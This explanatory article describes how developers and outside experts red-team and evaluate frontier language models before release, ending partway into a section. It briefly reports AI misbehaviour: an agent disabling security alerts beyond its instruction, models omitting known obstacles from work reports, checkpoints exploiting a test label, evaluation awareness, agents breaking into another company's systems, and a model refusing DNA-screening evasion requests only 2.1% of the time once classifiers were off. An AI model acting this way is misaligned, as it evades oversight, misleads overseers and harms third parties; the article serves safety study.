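# How people test frontier language models for safety and reliability before release

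## What is pre-release testing by people, and what is it looking for?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. Recent versions can also write code, search the web and operate other software. Before a developer releases a new model to the public, its staff test it for faults, usually with help from contractors and invited outsiders. Frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, get the most elaborate testing. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) build such models, and Microsoft tests the products it builds on OpenAI's models.

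Testers look for serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon or an agent that breaks into a computer without authorization. They also look for unreliability, such as invented facts, flattery, and claims that unfinished work is finished. What they find can lead a developer to fix the model. It can also lead the developer to postpone the release, or to disclose the fault and release anyway, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains.

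### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several of the stages. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns language and much general knowledge from large datasets. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach Astra to reason at length before it replies. It also built its rules for users under 18 into post-training.

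During training the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and people can start testing these well before there is a product. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (late 2026) describes tracking signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and using them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a training run. But Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that a checkpoint without post-training is harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do, and that the next version can make the findings obsolete.

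Internal deployment follows, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model before the public does. Astra was so capable at hacking that OpenAI had to take precautions even at this stage under its safety framework, its written rules linking dangerous capabilities to required protections. OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints and tightened access to them. It also made an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, a condition of internal use. After a period of restricted use, Astra became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Software monitored all of Astra's tool use and paged people who could stop it.

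Internal use also tests the model, because staff bring it real work, which creates situations that test designers don't think of. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and switched off security alerts.

Outside evaluators usually see a version close to the final one. The model then goes to a limited group of users. Astra went first to customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme and reached a select group of customers before the general public, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI took a similar approach with its 2022 image generator. Its *DALL·E 2* page describes starting with a few trusted users and adding more as the company learned what the system could and could not do. Testing continues after general release.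 Nearly three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised the model's published scores on a health evaluation after finding that it had misconfigured the original test.

### The terms testers use

In red teaming, people, or programs acting for them, deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The term comes from computer security, where a "red team" plays the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the large developers, defines red teaming for frontier models in its *Issue Brief* as a structured process for probing systems to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure.

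An evaluation, or "eval", is a repeatable test with fixed tasks and a scoring rule. Red teaming is good at finding problems nobody had thought of, and testers often follow it with evaluations to measure whether those problems are getting better or worse. For instance, red teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into strings of letters and digits. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI then built evaluations to measure whether one model could encrypt or compress a text so that another could recover it.

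An automated grader is a model or program that scores the tested model's answers in place of a person. It makes very large tests practical, but it also adds a second source of error, since it may mark a correct answer wrong.

A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, such as training to refuse certain requests. Others surround it, such as a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) that blocks dangerous exchanges regardless of how the model would have responded. Testers care about the difference because an outer safeguard can hide a weakness in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an example. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, received several variants of Astra's successor in October 2026, all with the same underlying checkpoint but with different safeguards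 switched on. One test asked for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With all the normal safeguards on, the system refused every time. With the outer biological classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all of them. Testing only the version meant for customers would have missed this problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a revised variant that refused every request on that test, before the public release on 17 November.

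The developer publishes a system card, a report that accompanies a model and describes its testing, risks and safeguards. Astra's card, for example, has chapters on health answers, hallucinations (false statements made confidently), attacks, alignment and dangerous capabilities. The developer writes the card itself, and NPR notes that it can give little detail about how the developer reached its results.

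### Safety failures and reliability failures

From here on, a safety failure means one that involves serious harm, deliberate misuse, or a model acting against its instructions. A reliability failure is wrong, inconsistent or misleading behaviour in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes between where a model is unlikely to give correct answers and what a user, possibly a hostile one, could do with it.

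The distinction between safety and reliability is useful, but the same wrong answer can be either kind of failure, depending on who is asking and what happens next. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day, and the model confidently gives double the true limit. If a student is checking revision notes against a textbook, this is a minor reliability failure, because the student corrects the error. If a patient with a fever acts on the answer, it can lead to liver damage. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses a question about drug doses to illustrate requests that the user means to be harmless but that carry a high risk of unintended harm.

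A correct answer can still be a safety failure if the person asking said earlier in the conversation that they wanted to take an overdose. A tester who checked only the number would mark it as a pass. Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves the feverish patient without help. For the person at risk, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure", as Anthropic put it in a passage quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A test that counts only refusals will therefore reward unhelpful models.

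Testing plans reflect the overlap between safety and reliability. The medical questions that Ahmad and colleagues suggest for red teamers include whether a new model has become over-confident and whether it invents more citations, which are reliability questions in a document about risk. A more recent example is harder to classify as one or the other. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to a system card passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For a user who wanted a working program, this is a reliability problem. OpenAI treats it as an alignment problem, which is reasonable because a model that leaves out what went wrong is also difficult to supervise.

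### Why this differs from testing ordinary software

A programmer testing a payroll system can usually tell what the right answer is, get the same result twice from the same input, and read the code to see which cases need checking. People testing a language model can rely on each of these much less.

The same model can answer the same question well on one run and badly on the next, because the software normally picks each next word with some element of chance. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic therefore recommends running each task several times, and SecureBio ran a virology benchmark on GPT-6.2 Astra at least ten times. Testers can still miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous reply to some question once in a thousand tries, and the tries are independent, a tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999 multiplied by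 itself a hundred times is roughly 0.90). To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, the tester would need about 3,000 tries, a number of conversations that a popular product handles very quickly.

An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed at least once. In one test in Astra's card, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it withholds unsafe help in every one of a set number of attacks. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would resist all of 100 such attempts only about 37% of the time.

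There is also no document that settles in advance what the right behaviour is in every case. OpenAI publishes a long statement of intended behaviour, the Model Spec, but testers keep finding things that the existing rules do not cover. Ahmad and colleagues describe how staff review the examples after a round of red teaming and decide which ones an existing policy governs. Where none does, staff either write a new policy or change the behaviour they want, so testing produces part of the standard used to judge the model. For example, red teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that could speak, sometimes imitated the user's own voice in its replies. OpenAI then had to build a test for departures from the approved voices.

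The range of inputs is also unlimited, because users can type anything, in any language, after any amount of earlier conversation. OpenAI concedes that it cannot put a model in every possible environment and relies on proxies. It treats how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations as an open research question. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can shift with something as small as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, and that a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. Agents make testing harder still, because every tool and every other agent adds more things that can vary.

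Unlike payroll software, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and then behave differently. In a recent OpenAI study, models that reasoned a great deal about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when observed. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models but were less useful for predicting how often any one model would misbehave.

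### What "human in the loop" means

Software now runs much of the testing. Models write attacks on other models, automated graders score thousands of answers overnight, and nobody reads most of the transcripts. Here, "human in the loop" means that people choose what to test, judge the results, or decide what to do about them, even if software writes the questions.

The Frontier Model Forum describes an early experiment at Google DeepMind in which one language model generated test questions, a second (a version of DeepMind's Gopher) answered them, and an automated scoring model picked out the harmful answers. The process produced about 500,000 test questions, far more than any team could write by hand. But people chose the harms to look for, including leaked data and bias against particular groups, and had to work out what the offensive replies implied for the model.

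Judging often takes the most expertise. SecureBio ran automated benchmarks on GPT-6.2 Astra and also had its virologists question the model directly, because it takes a specialist to recognise whether an answer would really help someone dangerous. Ryan reports that when a grader does the judging, Anthropic recommends checking it against human experts. People's involvement can be deep or nearly nominal. A manager who approves a release based on a single summary score is in the loop by this definition, but would not catch a bad test that way.

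### From DALL·E 2 to agents

OpenAI dates its use of outside red teamers for major releases to DALL·E 2. In February 2022 it invited 23 external researchers to look for flaws in that model, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In August it began recruiting experts for GPT-4, eventually 41 in fields from chemistry to education. From October Microsoft had more than 20 of its own specialists test the raw model, and later more than 50 test Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use it. The Frontier Model Forum describes the GPT-4 and Bing exercises along with one by Anthropic, which spent over 150 hours during 2023 with biosecurity experts to find out whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Most testing in these years treated a model as a chatbot. Many evaluations simply prompted it as a user would, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy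 third party evaluations* (2026). By 2026 developers were often testing agents that could work for many hours with tools and network access, and testing itself had become hazardous. That summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI imposed strict new controls on its training and evaluations. Developers also began giving outside testers more access. In October Anthropic started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports similar arrangements at OpenAI with METR and three other organisations.

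## Who does the testing, and how is the work divided?

The people who test a frontier model differ most in what they can see. An employee may have access to the model's private reasoning and the rules its filters follow. An outside virologist may see only the model's answers, but can tell whether they would work in a laboratory. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes much of this division of work, though more by task than by department.

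### Testers inside the company

Capability evaluators measure what a model could do without safeguards. For the most dangerous kinds of biology, OpenAI's evaluators test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, because a refusal does not show whether the model knows the answer.

OpenAI's security experts did similar work when they asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them offer ideas or steer the research, because it wanted to know what Astra could do alone. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Someone who knew less about browsers might have accepted the first result.

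Internal red teamers attack the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI lets them read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal policies that determine what the safeguards block. With this information, which outside users don't have, they can work out why an attack failed and adjust it, so they can find weaknesses more easily than a real attacker could.

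Alignment researchers look for misbehaviour that no user asked for. Those at OpenAI can see how the company's staff use its models, and they used those records to simulate more than 54,000 coding tasks with Astra. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also know what the training contained, whereas an outsider would have to rely on OpenAI's account. They wrote several of their tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have been trained on them.

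The people who write a model's behaviour policy decide what counts as a failure, which affects what a red teamer can report. When OpenAI rates the severity of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training to refuse), it first looks at how much forbidden help the jailbreak produces. If a tester thinks an answer is dangerous but the policy permits it, the tester is disagreeing with the policy rather than reporting a jailbreak. Policy writers also know about rules that testers can't observe in a conversation. Ahmad and colleagues point out that OpenAI enforces some policies by monitoring users and acting against their accounts, so the model's reply may not show everything that would happen to a real user who sent the same prompt.

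Product and infrastructure engineers know the software around the model, including the isolated environments in which agents are tested, so they can help identify when a score comes from the set-up rather than the model's ability. In one biology test, the model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some of Astra's earlier checkpoints inferred that there was only one, because a label in the test's software included the words "single_true". OpenAI noticed this in the transcripts, but a biologist who read only the final answers would have missed it. The discovery contributed to the decision to retire the test.

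OpenAI has disclosed more about where test findings go than about who manages the testers. For Astra, staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, including details that OpenAI withheld from the public because they could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, used the report in making its recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. It is unclear from this account whether a red teamer's manager is also responsible for meeting the launch date, which testers elsewhere have found to matter a good deal.

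### Outside experts and contractors

Outside experts often write the tests or set the standard for them, as well as attacking the model. For a biology test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote up laboratory procedures they had used and introduced realistic mistakes into them. The resulting 156 questions draw on practical knowledge that is not available online. Twelve other PhD experts then took the test. OpenAI set its warning level at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.44%. Three newer tests had no obvious warning level, so OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help it choose. It also held a two-day meeting of 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss which dangers the tests should cover.

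Clinicians can judge whether a reply would help someone in distress, a judgment that is hard to reduce to a list of forbidden words. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 170 mental health experts worked on an update to the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI reports that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. It deployed the update on 3 October 2025, about two months after GPT-5's release, so the public had already been using the earlier version.

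Lawyers can check whether a model has invented a case or sounds too sure of a doubtful point. Outsiders are even more clearly needed for languages, because a team that doesn't speak a language can't tell whether a reply in it is wrong or offensive. Testers can also be useful without trying to break the model. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the range of voices and accents among GPT-4o's testers helped OpenAI build tests of whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

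Private testing firms can see more than a customer but less than OpenAI's staff. Four of them looked for jailbreaks in Astra through an interface that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI does not name the firms in its account, and it reports that none of them found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria.

Contracted graders usually have the narrowest view. Ahmad and colleagues contrast ordinary chat windows, which let testers explore, with specialised platforms that show several answers side by side, with set questions about each. The set questions produce more uniform data but leave testers less room to follow up something strange. The amount of material can also be enormous. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) quotes a red teamer in Chinese e-commerce who described "a massive, third-party team contracted solely for compliance review".

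### How four companies have divided the work

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each contributed a case study to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*. The projects date from 2023 or earlier, so they show how the companies started red teaming rather than how they do it now.

OpenAI relied heavily on outsiders to test GPT-4. It chose them for their previous research or experience in particular areas of risk, and gave them early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards. Microsoft mostly used its own employees, including lawyers, policy staff, engineers and security specialists. For Bing Chat, they worked in weekly rounds, each covering a few features or risks, and passed the results to the teams that measured and fixed problems. Microsoft also let a small group of national security specialists try the raw GPT-4 model and then interviewed them,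 because its own staff could not cover that field.

Anthropic concentrated on biological threats alone. Its biosecurity experts helped identify which threats mattered, what currently stops people from carrying them out, and which tasks would show that a model could remove those obstacles. Then they questioned the model at length. Anthropic first had to teach them how to jailbreak it, because experts on pathogens are not necessarily good at attacking language models. It also gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that applies to the public.

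Google DeepMind ran the early experiment in which one language model wrote test questions for another. These questions were at least as effective as earlier human-written ones at producing offensive replies. But the case study has little information about who at DeepMind tests Gemini, or how many testers there are. The four case studies don't cover whom the testers reported to or who could overrule them.

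Microsoft still had its own AI red team in 2025, and it tested GPT-5. According to CyberScoop, Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, said the team found that the model had "one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model". Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, which gives it a strong reason to look for faults but also a reason to want the models to look safe.

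### How many people test a model

OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts for GPT-4. For GPT-5, in August 2025, it counted over 400 external testers and experts, who worked more than 9,000 hours, according to the system card as quoted by CyberScoop. That averages about 22 hours each. A group this large can cover many subjects, but its work is much less concentrated than the 150 hours Anthropic spent with biosecurity experts on one subject in 2023.

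The number of hours spent red teaming GPT-5 is uncertain, however. SC Media reports that an OpenAI spokesperson put internal and external red teaming together at about 5,000 hours, which is less than the system card's figure for outsiders alone. The spokesperson may have counted only some of the projects. The system card is the better source, since it is OpenAI's formal account of the testing.

More recent figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but they were trying the model on their own work and not necessarily attacking it. For Astra, besides the four private firms, OpenAI used SecureBio for biology, the security company Irregular for hacking, and Gray Swan for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. A firm may assign two people or fifty, so the number of firms doesn't show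 whether more people tested Astra than GPT-5. OpenAI estimates that part of its automated red teaming took 200,000 hours on a powerful AI chip, not counting the computing that the attacking models needed. These hours can't be converted into hours of human work, but they suggest that much of the growth has been in automated testing.

### Recruitment, pay and confidentiality

In 2023 OpenAI advertised for members of a Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside experts it could call on throughout development instead of recruiting before each big launch. It wanted people from fields including chemistry, child safety, anthropology and linguistics. It looked for people who spoke more than one language and came from different parts of the world, and it did not require experience with AI. OpenAI chose members for each project, and a member might work for as little as five hours in a year.

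OpenAI promised to pay members for their time on projects but did not advertise a rate. Members would work under non-disclosure agreements, and some of the work could stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their own research, and could discuss general methods and findings with other members between projects.

Testers' accounts broadly match these terms. In late 2024, four people who had tested OpenAI's models described the work to Sherwood News in *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. OpenAI paid its testers, though some declined the money. Two of the four asked to remain anonymous because of their non-disclosure agreements. One had tested five or six versions of GPT-4o over three months, getting a new version and particular functions to try every few weeks. In one phase of that project, OpenAI had testers talk to the model in real time through its iPhone app, as customers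 would.

Most of the four testers thought OpenAI took safety seriously and acted on the testers' findings. One described the staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work". These accounts are encouraging, but they come from a very small share of the testers, and confidentiality limits what the four can say about problems OpenAI did not fix.

OpenAI also wanted network members to have no conflicts of interest, which is difficult in practice. People who know a subject well often have research or a business in it, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that seeing a model early can give them an unfair advantage over competitors. Nathan Labenz, an AI researcher and company founder who tested an early GPT-4, published the instructions he received. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's email encouraged testers to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products".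 Asking testers to look for both faults and business opportunities may well make the testing more realistic, but it worsens the conflict of interest.

Testing firms have a different conflict of interest. They can still do honest work, but they have an obvious reason not to offend the developers that decide whether to hire them again. Leonard Tang, who runs Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that someone without any conflict of interest needed to check the large developers' claims. But OpenAI paid Haize Labs for its work on GPT-4o, and Anthropic was also a customer.

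### How company structure helps or blocks testers

Employees have more at stake than outsiders, and their position in the company can affect what they are able to find. To study this, Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or work close to it. They recruited through LinkedIn, WeChat and similar networks, then asked participants to suggest others. The 15 interviews after the first two averaged 46 minutes. The group included company red teamers, outsourced testers, engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, and five university researchers. Only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Two researchers coded the transcripts and looked for recurring themes.

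A sample like this can show how a problem arises, but not how common it is. It also isn't evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because many of the industry interviewees tested products for shopping, social media or therapy, which differ considerably from a frontier model before its release.

Timing caused much of the trouble. Eleven interviewees said red teaming began only after the software existed, and four said it came just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and perhaps a delay. One outsourced tester remembered his boss hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that the red team should let the "blue team" defending the system win. Blue teams are often larger and more senior than red teams. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. In another case, the whole red team consisted of part-time interns.

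Another tester worked on weather prediction software. His team made it produce reports of disasters that had not happened, which managers at first thought might be good publicity on social media. The team then got into the underlying system and could pause the weather sensors connected to it. The defenders could not fix this, and the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Finding one bad answer would probably have caused less trouble, because nobody would have had to redesign the product.

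Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance. They also describe "mediocracy", in which a company does just enough to satisfy regulators. The e-commerce red teamer said her company did not intend to be the least compliant in the industry, but was content to be the second least. A tester on one government chatbot worked from an official list of four to five thousand sensitive words. At a social media company, a team of four divided a keyword list between them and discussed only their assigned words. Keyword testing can find a forbidden word, but it will miss harmful advice in ordinary language.

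Familiarity with a developer can also make testers less effective. One researcher said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the defenders expect them. On another project, a manager told testers to skip attacks already described online because the engineers would have fixed them. That assumption is risky because a new version of a model can bring back an old weakness, which is why OpenAI reran known jailbreaks on Astra. However, OpenAI values familiarity in the private firms it hires repeatedly, because they learn its policies and improve their attacks from one launch to the next. Both views are plausible, and a developer that keeps its experienced testers would benefit from adding some new ones.

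Domain experts did not always solve the problem either. Psychologists advised one therapy product on its questionnaires, which worked well when a human therapist used them. But users became impatient or anxious when an AI asked all the questions, so the team had to shorten the questionnaires. The psychologists knew therapy but not how people would react to this product. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely used research on actual users and gave vague answers when asked whom they were trying to protect.

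Interviewees gave fewer examples of company structure helping. An outsourced tester made up for the shortage of staff by having ChatGPT rewrite false stories in many versions, and his small team began to lead the exercises. University researchers found it easier to take problems to regulators, whose attention companies mostly tried to avoid. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming much earlier and involving users. An earlier start makes sense given what interviewees said about late changes, but the study did not compare early and late testing, so it can't show how much difference that would make.

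### Exposure to disturbing material

Some testers spend their working day reading threats and descriptions of abuse, or looking at violent and sexual images. They may also have to think like the people who want such material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this work can harm testers psychologically and make them less productive, and they are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups.

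Ren and colleagues report that images and video were particularly hard on testers, as was repetitive labelling, which one tester compared to spending an hour or two as the subject of a psychological experiment. A female red teamer said her company had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women. A male colleague, who had resigned before she joined, told her that looking at such images could affect his sex life, and managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to leave. The change may have solved the managers' staffing problem, but it only shifted the harmful work to other people.

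Most companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his employer might give some guidance in meetings but expected staff to look after their own mental health. Colleagues supported each other informally, although one felt he was adding to the others' distress.

This is good evidence that some testers suffer and get little help, but it doesn't show how many. Ren and colleagues did not measure symptoms or compare testers with people in other jobs. They cite earlier research on social media moderators, many of whom reported post-traumatic stress disorder after long exposure to violent or discriminatory content. Testing is similar enough to moderation for this to be a serious warning, but we can't assume that an expert who tests a model for five hours a year is as likely to become ill as a contractor who labels images every day.

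As remedies, Ahmad and colleagues propose mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, which means telling people what they are likely to see before they agree to the work. They recommend that organisers take these steps, but do not report how well the steps work. They also suggest using automated red teaming to reduce the time people spend on unpleasant material. This should help, but one tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that tools that could take over the labelling of harmful content have to learn from examples that people have labelled.

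## How is a testing campaign run from start to finish?

A testing campaign is a planned round of testing with a set scope, team, model version and report format. Ahmad and colleagues divide OpenAI's campaigns with outside red teamers into four steps. Staff first decide what to test and who should test it. Next, they choose which version of the model the testers will get. They then give the testers an interface, instructions and guidance on writing up the results. Finally, they sort through the findings and build evaluations from them. This account dates from November 2024, when most campaigns tested models that only answered in conversation. The steps still make sense for the agents of 2026, but each now involves more decisions.

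OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a four-phase campaign to test the company's first model to take in and produce speech directly. More than 100 outsiders from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested the model between early March and late June 2024. Ten people began with an early checkpoint, in conversations of a single message and reply. Thirty then tested checkpoints with the first safeguards, and 65 tested later ones with better safeguards. In the last phase, 65 people tested near-final versions through the iPhone app.

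### Deciding what to test

Planning starts with a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm, and to whom. Staff then choose areas to test based on early test results, the abilities they expect to have improved, problems with previous models, and the new model's likely uses. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving testers specific questions for each area. For example, "bias" is too vague to test, so a tester can check whether the model judges two loan applications differently when they differ only in the applicant's religion.

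Developers choose testers to suit the areas they want to test. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the risk of a model acting on its own to gain power. For the image generator DALL·E 3, it was more interested in experience with misleading pictures and biased portrayals. Human testers are most useful where nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure. If a reliable evaluation already exists, staff can run it instead.

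Employees usually make the first list of what to test because they know the model best. Outsiders may then look only where employees expect trouble, so Ahmad and colleagues want the outsiders to help revise the list.

Teams can easily skip this thinking if they start from a ready-made set of test questions. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to make models misbehave. Ten reused existing datasets and often adopted those datasets' definitions of harm. One interviewee found that a popular dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same few actions in different words. Another focused on illegal activity because he considered false news about celebrities less serious, which is a defensible choice but was based on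 his own judgment rather than any study of who might be harmed.

None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science. However, 15 were PhD students and only 3 came from industry, so the interviews are weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic plans a campaign.

In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI also said that outside evaluators should decide in advance whether their results will support a claim about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or how it compares with another model. An evaluator testing whether a model can do something at all should give it the best tools available. To compare two models fairly, the evaluator should test both under the same conditions, even if neither then performs at its best. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims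 about capabilities and safeguards or add evidence to them. Developers also need people to do the broader job of looking for risks that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing the version of the model

The version that testers receive limits what they can find. Ahmad and colleagues describe four levels of access:

| Version of the model | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of the model's abilities and underlying risks, in time to influence post-training | How safe the released product will be, or everything the finished model will be able to do |
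| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and which abilities post-training has added | How safe the released product will be, because some safeguards are still missing |
| Before release, with safeguards in the model and around it | Whether filters and other outer safeguards work together with the model | The full effect of account monitoring and enforcement, which may not be in place yet |
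| After release, as users have it | How the whole system behaves, including enforcement and connected tools | Anything in time to protect the first users |

A campaign can move through several of these levels, as GPT-4o's did. Early access gives the developer time to make large changes, but findings from late access are more likely to apply to the product. OpenAI continued to test at more than one level in 2026. According to OpenAI's system card, the company ran its evaluations of difficult conversations on GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards because it wanted the model to behave well enough on its own.

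A description of an agent test needs to cover more than the model and its safeguards, because the result also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier material so that the model could keep using it. The result also depends on how many tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, the agent is allowed to use. In one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the higher limit, so even that test didn't show the most the model could do.

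OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators report the harness, tools, safeguards and budget along with the score. It also asks people measuring its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its coding agent, since many users will use the models that way.

Choosing a version now also means deciding where it can safely run, because an agent without safeguards can affect other people's computers, whereas a chatbot without them may show the tester disturbing text. Some outside tests of hacking ability lower a model's safeguards to measure what it could do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test.

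### Giving testers an interface and instructions

OpenAI has given testers several kinds of interface. A tester with direct access through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, can write a script that tries hundreds of variations of a prompt. The ordinary product is slower to test but closer to what users will experience.

Testers usually receive instructions covering what the model can do, its safeguards, which risks matter most and how to record results. Ahmad and colleagues describe letting testers explore freely when the aim is to discover new risks. In a more structured campaign, testers may receive fixed topics, threat models and a set format for their findings.

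Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that the wording of red teaming instructions can affect what testers find. They first collected 228 earlier red teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions varied along 13 dimensions, including their length, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Testers in one exercise were simply asked to make the AI behave badly, while instructions in others named a particular risk and divided it into subcategories. Testers could therefore be given very different tasks in two exercises meant to test the same model for the same harm.

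Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which software agents followed the instructions in place of people. They started with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the testing company Gray Swan and the UK AISI. A model rewrote each set to cover three types of harm (harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, from a broad area of harm to one specific harm. This produced 45 instruction sets (5 × 3 × 3). An attacking model generated 100 attempts from each set, and the researchers tried every attempt on five models, for a total of 22,500 responses. They removed failed responses, which left 20,812, and a separate model judged whether each one gave usable harmful help.

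| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| How specifically they named the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Success fell from 14.6% with broad instructions to 12.5% with specific ones for physical harm, and from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy. For psychological harm, specific instructions worked best, at 22.7%. The unadjusted figures for length can also mislead, because short instructions did better than long ones once the researchers adjusted for other differences.

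The evidence is strongest for specificity, because Feffer and colleagues varied it deliberately. They did not vary length, examples or definitions in the same way. Whether an instruction set contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from, and those texts differed in many other ways. The effect of definitions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The 100 attempts generated from one instruction set are also likely to resemble each other. Their statistical model accounted for differences between the original texts, types of harm and target models, but not between individual instruction sets, so the results may look more certain than they are.

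The main patterns appeared again when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and when they used it as the target, so the patterns are less likely to have come from a quirk of one small model.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to human testers. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacking model a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition of harm may trigger a refusal. A definition won't make a human tester refuse, and it might help by making clear what to look for. A high success rate is also not a campaign's only aim. Finding five different faults tells the developer more than finding the same fault fifty times, even though the success rate is lower.

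A more general result probably does matter for human campaigns. In the experiment, the type of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model (typical factors of about 1.24 and 1.31). If a developer reports that testers found few psychological harms, readers need to know whether the testers were asked to look for them. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them if the exact text could help attackers. A campaign could also give different groups of testers different instructions, which would take little effort and make the findings less dependent on one person's wording.

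### Recording a finding

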